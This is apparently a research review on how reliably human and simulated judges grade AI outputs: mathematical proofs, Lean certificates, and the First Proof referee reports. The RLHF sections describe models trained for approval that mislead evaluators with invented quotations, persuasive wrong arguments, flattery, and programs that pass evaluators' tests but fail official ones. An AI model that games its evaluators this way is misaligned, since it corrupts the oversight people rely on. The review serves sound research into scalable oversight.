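Chance agreement is how often two graders would match if each kept their usual mix of grades but assigned them at random. κ is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved, so perfect agreement gives κ = 1 and agreement no better than chance gives κ = 0. The IMProofBench pairs have 56.2% observed agreement and κ = 0.40, which implies chance agreement of about 27%, since (0.562 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.40.

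Agreement in the Open Proof Corpus can also be expressed as κ, if the proofs with two verdicts had the same mix of accepted and rejected proofs as the rest. Two judges who each accept 43% of proofs at random would match in 0.43² + 0.57² = 51% of cases, so κ = (0.904 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.80. People may well judge competition proofs more reliably than research proofs, but the κ values don't establish that they judge them twice as reliably, because the graders were answering different questions. The research graders had to decide whether an attempt made "minor" or "major" progress, which is partly a matter of taste, and this form of κ penalizes a one-point difference as much as a three-point one.

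Both projects then treat the human grade as the ground truth for everything else. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5 judges proofs with 90.8% accuracy, on a par with people, where accuracy means agreement with the human label. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a flawless judge would score only 95%, and a judge that made the same mistakes as the graders could score higher. Most builders of proof benchmarks use this method, understandably, because they want to measure AI systems and not graders. But it hides human error, because there is nothing left to check the human grades against.

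### What disagreement still reveals

Disagreement between judges puts a lower limit on their error even when nobody knows the right verdicts. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on the same proofs, and each proof has one right verdict. Where the judges disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their error rates, *d* the share of proofs on which they disagree, and *b* the share on which both are wrong. Adding the two judges' errors counts each disagreement once and each shared mistake twice:

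*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*b*

average error = *d*/2 + *b*

Since *b* can't be negative, the average error is at least *d*/2. In the Open Proof Corpus, judges differ on 9.6% of proofs (*d*), so they are wrong on at least 4.8% of all proofs on average. This minimum applies only to the average, because one judge might be perfect and the other wrong on all 9.6%.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that an individual judge is wrong on 5% of proofs, which is almost the lowest error rate consistent with judges agreeing on 90.4% of them. They assume that judges err independently at the same rate *p*, and solve 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*². Under that assumption, two judges are both wrong on only about 0.26% of proofs, so *b* is close to zero. The agreement rate is not evidence for this. If *b* were 5%, the judges could still agree on 90.4% of proofs, but their average error rate would be 9.8%. The equation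 also has a second solution, *p* = 95%, which we can rule out only because we already trust Olympiad contestants not to be wrong nearly every time.

The judges may not have been independent. After several hundred proofs, they began to see a summary of possible gaps written by the model o4-mini, which they said made them faster and more accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the judges then agreed with o4-mini's verdicts more often, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring about one kind of bias, but two judges who read the same summary may both skip a step that it doesn't mention, which would raise *b* without showing up as disagreement.

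The disagreements also suggest that the judges erred mainly by accepting flawed proofs. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof. If all of them had arisen that way, judges would have disagreed on 9.6 / 57, or 17%, of the flawed proofs, which made up about 57% of the total. Their average false acceptance rate would then be at least half that, or 8.4%, so the overall figure of 5% would understate the risk for a developer who mainly worries about accepting bad work.

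With a third judge, researchers can also estimate each judge's error rate, provided that errors are independent. If two judges disagree on a fraction *d* of proofs and have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, then 1 − 2*d* equals (1 − 2*e*₁) × (1 − 2*e*₂). Three pairs of judges give three equations for the three error rates. Suppose judges 1 and 2 differ on 10% of proofs, judges 1 and 3 on 14%, and judges 2 and 3 on 18%. Their error rates are then about 2.6%, 7.8% and 12.1%. Like a majority vote, though, this method misses any mistake that all the judges share.

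All of this assumes that each proof has one right verdict. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who had accepted it usually kept their verdict after reading an objection raised by others. Someone who had overlooked a mistake would presumably have changed their mind, so at least part of the disagreement seems to have been about what a proof is allowed to leave out. A marking scheme can reduce that part by setting a rule for what may be left out, but it won't help a judge who misses an error.

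### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions used in the statement. Human readers can't offer a comparable guarantee. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) points out that the public expects journal referees to guarantee correctness, which is the service they are least able to provide for long proofs.

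Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, give an example from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics. A manuscript called HyperbolicObstruction requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape assembled from triangles, edges and points. The Lean version omits the requirement of two dimensions, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Its proof can therefore be sound without establishing the manuscript's theorem.

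Careful people make such slips too. Flyspeck was a long project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a mismatch that a reader later noticed between the formal theorem and the intended one. The theorem says that within a ball of radius *r*, the density of a packing is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. The intended version has a single constant *c* that works for every packing, but the formal version puts "for every packing" before "there is a constant", so each packing may have its own *c*. For any one packing, both versions give the same limit as *r* grows, but only the intended one gives a bound at a particular radius that holds for all packings.

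These cases don't show how common mismatches are. Qiu and colleagues labelled 110 of 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects as mismatched, but they had searched the projects' histories for suspicious cases. Some labels may also be wrong, because GPT-6 Astra produced the first set and a person reviewed only the cases where the model's answer was uncertain.

Checking even a short statement can take a lot of expertise. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured the files and found 20.6 megabytes of proofs, which Lean's kernel checks, and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, which a person has to check. The statements contain 218 definitions of their own, though they could have relied more on definitions in Lean's shared library that many mathematicians have already examined. Whoever checks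 the statements needs to know both Lean and the field. At the time, the project's records described the work as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed it.

The difficulty is smaller when people agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, mathematicians had already settled in public what the problem meant, so the remaining task was to confirm that the new proof proved exactly that statement. The formal certificate existed before a complete human-readable proof did.

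A further complication in testing human judges is that Lean checks a formal proof, while the judge usually reads a prose one. The prose may omit something it needs even when the theorem is true and its Lean proof is sound. When Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, translated a large part of statistical learning theory into about 30,000 lines of Lean, they had to supply assumptions and details that standard textbooks had left implicit. A judge who rejects a prose proof for such a gap may be right, even though Lean accepts a proof of the same theorem.

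If researchers can't produce a Lean proof, that doesn't show whether the prose proof is valid either, since the translator may have run out of time or Lean's library may lack the necessary background. To certify that a prose proof is flawed, they would have to show in Lean that one of its steps is false, for instance by proving a counterexample. A study that scored human verdicts against Lean would therefore need formal evidence about the argument each judge read, not just about the theorem.

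### First Proof: experts reading machine-written arguments

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, they released ten problems and let anybody try. OpenAI's chief scientist said he and his colleagues believed six of the company's ten solutions were probably correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Scientific American's later article *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of OpenAI's solutions appeared correct. Google seemed to have solved six, but experts disagreed about one of those.

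People had trouble with these proofs partly because the errors were not the kind that people make. Scientific American describes models that cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or buried a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that no human who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes. Mathematicians can usually take a colleague's confident, fluent use of the vocabulary as a sign of understanding, but the same habit leads them to accept incorrect proofs from these models. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

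For the second batch, in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. The organisers gave each solution a random animal name to hide which system had written it, and two or three referees read each one. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and the first two counted as a pass. Referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions were asked whether they would trust another expert to fix the problem without checking the fix. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

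According to the referees' reports, solutions often worked through the routine steps in great detail but hurried past the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain it. This could easily mislead a less expert judge. One solution quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, and deduced the answer in a few lines. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

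Another solution, by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, was presented as a complete proof about an equation driven by random noise. It cited a result as holding everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on a negligible set. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. All three referees rejected the solution, but Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate. Non-experts supplying rewards in training might well have rewarded this solution.

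Even the specialists found some proofs hard to judge. One referee considered a solution essentially flawless technically but warned that its arguments were "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another proof depended on a supposedly known fact and gave two citations for it, one covering a special case and the other irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on this proof. They decided that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. Both grades count as failures, so a pass/fail record would not show this disagreement.

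First Proof had no independent check on its referees, so we can't estimate their error rate from it. The referees met in one place and could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification. The organisers told them to reach their own verdicts, but their agreement is still weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

Barkallah and colleagues later turned the reports into a test for automatic proof graders. They dropped one of the four systems and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 16 solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct. This selection makes the labels more reliable but removes the proofs that people find hardest to judge, so a grader will probably look better on the remaining ones. With only three correct proofs, the test can barely measure how often a grader rejects a correct proof.

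In the third batch, in October 2026, about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, whereas earlier grades had combined them (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). First Proof (2026) also introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

The best system, ProofCouncil, answered nine of the ten problems correctly, and every problem had at least one correct solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scoring scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this threshold allows minor errors that are easy to fix. It also advises against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. A judge calibrated on labels from one batch might appear to get better or worse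 on the other only because the standard for a correct proof had changed.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten proofs

The ten results that OpenAI published in August allow a small comparison between human verdicts and Lean's. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reviews from their own review project, one to three for each result, and found no confirmed error in any of the main results.

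This agrees with Lean, but it is a weak test of the reviewers. Lean had accepted formal versions of all ten results, so the reviewers had little opportunity to accept one wrongly. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have had an excellent record. The Lean proofs were also public, so reviewers had reason to expect the results to be true.

The reviews could still reveal false rejections, and one did. An early review of the sixth result, which concerns quantum information, reported that a key condition was reversed. The condition involved the probability of failure, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a letter. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which changed the symbol to the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and might even have led to a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew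 it after inspecting the typeset version. A table of verdicts would record this as an ordinary judging error, even though the judge's reasoning was fine and the mistake was in the extracted text. Anyone who tests judges on technical material should check that the judges see the same symbols as the person who wrote the answer key.

Neither review of the eighth result confirmed an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones. The second reviewer thought several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the result as "verification incomplete" rather than averaging the two recommendations. This classification distinguishes between finding a gap and being unable to check, which accept-or-reject verdicts do not.

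The fourth result caused a public dispute. It disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups are fully determined by algebras built from them. Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. Commentators then found an apparent mistake in the critique, which itself looked machine-written. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi cited the dispute as one that Lean had failed to settle.

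Lean's check had resolved more of the dispute than Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. They report that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way, so the kernel had already checked that the groups have it. People still had to check the other definitions in the statement. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a mathematician named Zhou independently found a counterexample to the same conjecture, with AI assistance, so OpenAI's proof is no longer the only evidence that the conjecture is false.

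In October, OpenAI released 372 more results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported within days that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, so at least 4.6% of the results had a problem when OpenAI published them. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the other 58%, more than 200 results, confidence still depended on readers finding any remaining errors.

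## How human error changes when models seek approval or judges get AI help

The First Proof referees graded solutions by AI systems that had never received a reward from them. But when judges help train a model, the model changes in response to their verdicts. These judges may also work with an AI assistant and adopt its mistakes. In experiments with known answers, each of these changes was associated with error rates at least about 15 percentage points higher on some kinds of answer. A judge's error rate measured in one situation may therefore be badly off in another.

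### Training a model for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the first task, a model answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), perhaps 3,700 words, and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes, too little time to read it all. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases.

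The answer key for the passages came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's official tests, an average of 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each time with a different simulated judge. The task-specific judge imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, while the general one predicted which of two chatbot replies ordinary users would prefer. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a judge. Evaluators in a trial had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests.

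| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed.

The false acceptance rates are the cleanest comparison because they cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading task had only two options, so both versions of the model gave the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed.

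The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or quoted irrelevant text. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found the invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program it wrote before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout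 made the fault easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and showed people a sample of the results. False acceptances rose much less, which suggests that most of the harm came from the flawed reward rather than from training itself.

### A challenge to the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) describe serious problems they found in this experiment's code while trying to build on it. The code cut passages to about a tenth of their average length before giving them to the model. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the originals and classified 86–88% of them as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The simulated judge received none of the passage. Neither the model nor its judge usually had enough information to determine the right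 answer, so the training could reward little except a convincing argument.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the general reward. They gave both the model and the judge the whole passage, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the old, shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators struggled with.

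This is strong evidence that ordinary training does not produce the original result by default. Chandna and colleagues think the risk is real but the reported effects are probably much too large. They add that some commercial systems have learned to mislead people after training on user feedback.

The challenge weakens the point about calibration less, because the human evaluators had the full passage and still accepted the same wrong answers far more often once the arguments had changed. The flawed set-up also resembles asking questions that are too hard for both the model and its judge, a problem that developers can't fix by repairing code.

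Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the wrong answers were in their corrected version. More convincing wrong answers could cancel most of the benefit of a more accurate model. If a model is right half the time and people accept 46.7% of its wrong answers, about 23% of all its answers are both wrong and accepted. If training raises accuracy to 72% and leaves the false acceptance rate unchanged, the figure drops to 13%. If the false acceptance rate also rises to 70.2%, as in the original study, the figure drops only to 20%.

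*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) shows that a model can also change people's error rates without further training. People took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer in a live chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded them more often than human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed. Accuracy rose when the model argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones. Its influence faded over repeated conversations, so a single session may overstate how far people will follow a model with fixed tactics, though a model in training can change its tactics.

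*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, after adjusting for a message's other features, messages with flattery had 1.83 times the odds of persuading someone, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This correlation doesn't show that flattery caused the extra success, but if it did, training on people's verdicts would reinforce flattery.

### When judges take over an assistant's mistakes

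Giving the judge an AI assistant is an obvious response to persuasive wrong answers. Shi and colleagues also tested this, and raters with AI help made most of the study's 35,613 judgements. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets and included factual questions, possible lies by AI systems and plans that might be unsafe.

Claude Sonnet got 65.3% of the items right, slightly more than the unassisted committees' 62.5%, but the two often got different items wrong. Someone who always picked whichever of the two was right would have scored 78.0%, so people had many chances to correct the model.

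Other raters got one of two kinds of help. Sonnet gave some of them up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. For others, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table splits the committees' accuracy by whether the model got the item right when answering separately. The numbers for items the models got right are inferred from the other published figures.

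| Items | Share of items | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All (candidate answers) | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini right | 63.5% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemini wrong | 36.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All (divided task) | 100% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy changed by two points at most. But out of every 1,000 items, unassisted committees corrected about 127 of Sonnet's 347 errors, while committees that saw Sonnet's candidate answers corrected only about 71. If people are included to catch the model's mistakes, nearly half of that benefit was lost when they saw its answers.

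Worryingly, raters of potentially unsafe plans missed more of the detailed unsafe ones when they had AI help. They recognised 89.7% of these plans without help, but 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the kind of help. Their false acceptance rate rose from about 10% to 19% or 15%, although their accuracy on safe plans improved.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When the model's favourite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one in a dataset about lying, and 16% in a dataset about people's preferences, which is worse than choosing at random. Raters didn't know which candidate the model favoured, so the rationale for its favourite may have been the most convincing. Dividing up the task had a different weakness, because on questions about culture Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself and people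 mostly reviewed its answers.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and don't claim that the help caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Each kind of help came from a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. The "right" and "wrong" rows are based on answers the models gave separately, not on the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting.

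They caught two mistakes that are useful to know about when planning a similar test. On one set of factual questions, the unassisted committees had about seven votes per question because they included ratings left over from earlier work, while the assisted committees had roughly three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so help appeared to reduce accuracy when it hadn't. On another dataset, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which made one kind of help look much better than it was.

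### Showing evidence without a verdict

An earlier experiment at Google DeepMind controlled more tightly who got which kind of help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences from Gemini's answers for factual errors. Trained fact-checkers supplied the ground truth. An AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, but only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was lowest. Individual people without help got 67.3% of those 280 right, so human judgments could improve on the AI's for these sentences.

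Jain and colleagues split raters into ten separate groups, one without help and nine with different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. Three of the groups show the pattern:

| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

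The "about 45%" follows from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did best when it was right and much worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Raters who saw only search results and quotations improved when the assistant was right and did no worse when it was wrong. This may be because they had to draw their own conclusions, or because the quotations were often sound even when the assistant's conclusion wasn't.

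Jain and colleagues let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about. For the other 280, they used the majority vote of people who were given quotations. This combination was 91.3% accurate, which was better than the AI alone, although they had chosen the confidence threshold on the same data.

Warnings and financial incentives did not solve raters' overreliance on the assistant. Every group with help read a warning that the assistant could be wrong. In a follow-up, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still agreed with it when it was wrong.

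Another group of raters saw two opposing arguments, as in a very short debate. They didn't follow the assistant's mistakes, but they got only 64.9% right, slightly less than raters with no help. Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. The text was also twice as long as in any other condition, so some raters may have ignored it.

The error rates also changed with practice, and an assistant that helps beginners can make the same people less accurate once they have learned the job. In a later round, unassisted raters got 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences right, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer helped, and raters who saw everything, including the assistant's verdict and confidence, got only 70.0% right.

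### Knowing that a system is usually right

Many debate experiments assign an AI adviser to the wrong side half the time, so a judge who always trusts it does no better than chance. In ordinary use, judges know that a capable model is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people in this more realistic situation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

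One study recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer and argument and revised their estimates. The instructions described GPT-4 as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, participants gave a final estimate. Half of them also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

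Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more for the right ones. Several participants explained that they had found nothing against the answer, and one added that "more often than not, AI is correct". The list may have been little use because, in the experts' judgment, only 39% of its suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong would steer a non-expert towards the truth.

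Some deference is reasonable. Someone who knows only that a system is right three times in four should give its answer a probability of 75%, and should raise that slightly if a search finds no objection. But across many wrong answers, good research should lower confidence in them on average.

Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence as log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the participant gives to the model's answer. A search that finds no contradiction should add ln(0.95 / 0.80), or 0.17, to the log odds. A contradiction should subtract ln(0.20 / 0.05), or 1.39. The average change for wrong answers is then:

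0.80 × 0.17 − 0.20 × 1.39 ≈ −0.14

The average is also negative for any other pair of unequal rates, as long as the judge knows them. The increase that Recchia and colleagues observed therefore suggests that people gave too much weight to finding no objection, or too little to the objections they found. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, so a few with unusually misleading evidence could also explain the increase.

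The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that the system is usually right, because every participant had the same instructions. To isolate it, researchers would have to tell some participants that the system is unreliable, or tell them nothing, while keeping its answers the same.

A judge who defers to a model can still score well. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions people were right more often after shorter conversations. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. A person who does this, knows 30% of the answers and has a model that is right on 75% of the rest would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75, or 82.5%. But that person would never catch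 the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer, which are the mistakes a developer most needs a judge to catch.

### What a calibration test has to copy

Above all, researchers should test judges on answers from the model being trained, to the kinds of question it is being trained on. A fixed set of old answers would have missed the rise in false acceptances that Wen and colleagues measured. Developers want to know the judge's error rate before training, but the answers needed for the test don't exist yet. The best available approach is probably to pause training at intervals, collect new answers, establish which are correct and measure the judge's error rate again.

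Those answers should also come from the same optimisation, with the same reward and about as much training. Asking a model to write misleading answers is easier but may produce different mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but barely better than guessing on programs from the model Wen and colleagues had trained. People could likewise catch crude attempts to deceive them but miss errors that training has made harder to spot.

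If judges will have an AI assistant, they should have the same one in the test. The results also depend on whether judges see the assistant's verdict or only evidence, what they know about its reliability, how many of them vote, and how much practice they have had. Researchers should also report accuracy separately for the items on which the assistant is wrong, because overall accuracy can hide a large change on those items.

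Collecting enough items that the assistant gets wrong is expensive when the assistant is accurate. If it errs on 5% of items, researchers need about 6,000 items to obtain 300 errors. They could save money by adding errors, but judges might then notice that the assistant is unreliable and trust it less than they would in training.

Time limits should match too, although none of these experiments varied the limit. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes, and even before training they disagreed with the unhurried readers who produced the answer key on more than 40% of answers. The right limit may also depend on the assistance. Every kind of help in Jain and colleagues' experiment made people slower, so a limit that suits unassisted judges could leave assisted ones too little time to check the assistant's output.

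## Whether a simulated judge matches the people it stands for

During training, a simulated judge gives nearly all the verdicts. Measurements of human judges apply to it only if it judges as they do. Developers usually check this by counting how often the simulated judge and a person reach the same verdict. This agreement rate is useful, but it doesn't show how often the simulated judge is right.

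### How developers build simulated judges

The simplest method is to give an existing model the question and the arguments, and ask it to pick a winner. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions on subjects including mathematics, logic and science. On every set, the judge was more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser assigned to a random side. Debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. The study had no human judges, and Kenton and colleagues list a comparison with them as future work. They also suspect that developers had tuned the judge models mainly to answer questions, so judging a debate was an unfamiliar task.

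A model prompted in this way is often more accurate than the people it represents. On the claims about little-known technologies that Carro and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before any debate, about twice as often as people. Carro and colleagues therefore tried to give model judges the beliefs that people held. When the prompt told Claude to hold a false general belief about the topic, its accuracy fell to 13.1% before a debate and 8.1% after. With a true belief, it went from 91.4% to 93.4%. Overall, the debates hardly changed Claude's accuracy, whereas people improved by 16 percentage points. The prompt reproduced a belief but not people's willingness to give it up. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more after debates, rising from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false belief, so the result depends on the model as well as the prompt.

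A persona adds details such as age, education and politics. In smaller open models, Carro and colleagues combined a persona with a stated belief and an adjustment to the model's internal activity along a direction they had linked to that belief. With all three, the models answered in line with the intended belief 79% of the time, but debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any of the models.

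Developers can also train a model on human verdicts, as Wen and colleagues did for their reading task. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten model judges score answers for qualities such as truthfulness and clarity, then trained a small model to combine the ten scores into the one a person would give. The small model accounted for 58% of the variation in the target scores, compared with 50% for a rescaled average of the ten. However, the target scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the experiment shows only that models can learn to predict another model's scores.

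Sprejer and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some of the training scores. The learned judge still accounted for more than half of the variation when up to 30% of the scores had random noise, but for less than 40% of it when 50% had consistent distortions, such as a reluctance to use either end of the scale. The percentages of corrupted scores differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the argument that a simulated judge learns consistent errors and is mostly unaffected by random ones.

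### Why agreement does not settle accuracy

Suppose that people are wrong on 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and that a simulated judge differs from them on 10%. With only two possible verdicts, anyone who differs from a wrong verdict is right. Let *h* be the human error rate, *d* the share of questions on which the simulation differs, and *x* the share on which the human is wrong and the simulation differs. The simulation is wrong when it repeats a human mistake, which happens on *h* − *x* of the questions, and when it departs from a correct human verdict, which happens on *d* − *x*. Hence:

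simulation's error rate = *h* + *d* − 2*x*

Here *x* can be anything from 0% to 10%, so the simulation can be wrong on anywhere from 20% of the questions to none. The table gives three possibilities for 1,000 questions, with 90% agreement in every row:

| Where the simulation differs | Both right | Only human wrong | Only simulation wrong | Both wrong | Simulation's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
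| Only where the human is wrong | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Regardless of whether the human is wrong | 810 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 18% |
| Only where the human is right | 800 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20% |

To find out which row of the table they are in, researchers need three labels for each checkable item: the truth, the human verdict and the simulated verdict. They should also fill in the table separately for correct and flawed outputs, because a simulation that matches people on nearly all correct proofs may still accept flawed ones that people would have rejected. If flawed proofs are rare in the test, these errors will barely lower overall agreement.

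Most studies collect two human labels per item and use agreement between people as the standard. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI responses, had six people label 90 items, with two people on each. The model judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. These rates are close, but a judge that made no mistakes would agree with people more often than people agree with each other, because only the people would make errors. If all the errors were independent, these figures would imply error rates of about 6% for people and 8% for the model. With 90 items, that difference could easily be chance.

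Agreement also depends on which people the researchers ask. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. The same model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's scores did, which suggests that the two groups were judging different things. A developer who reports that a simulated judge "agrees with humans" therefore needs to say which humans, and whether the training is supposed to reflect their verdicts.

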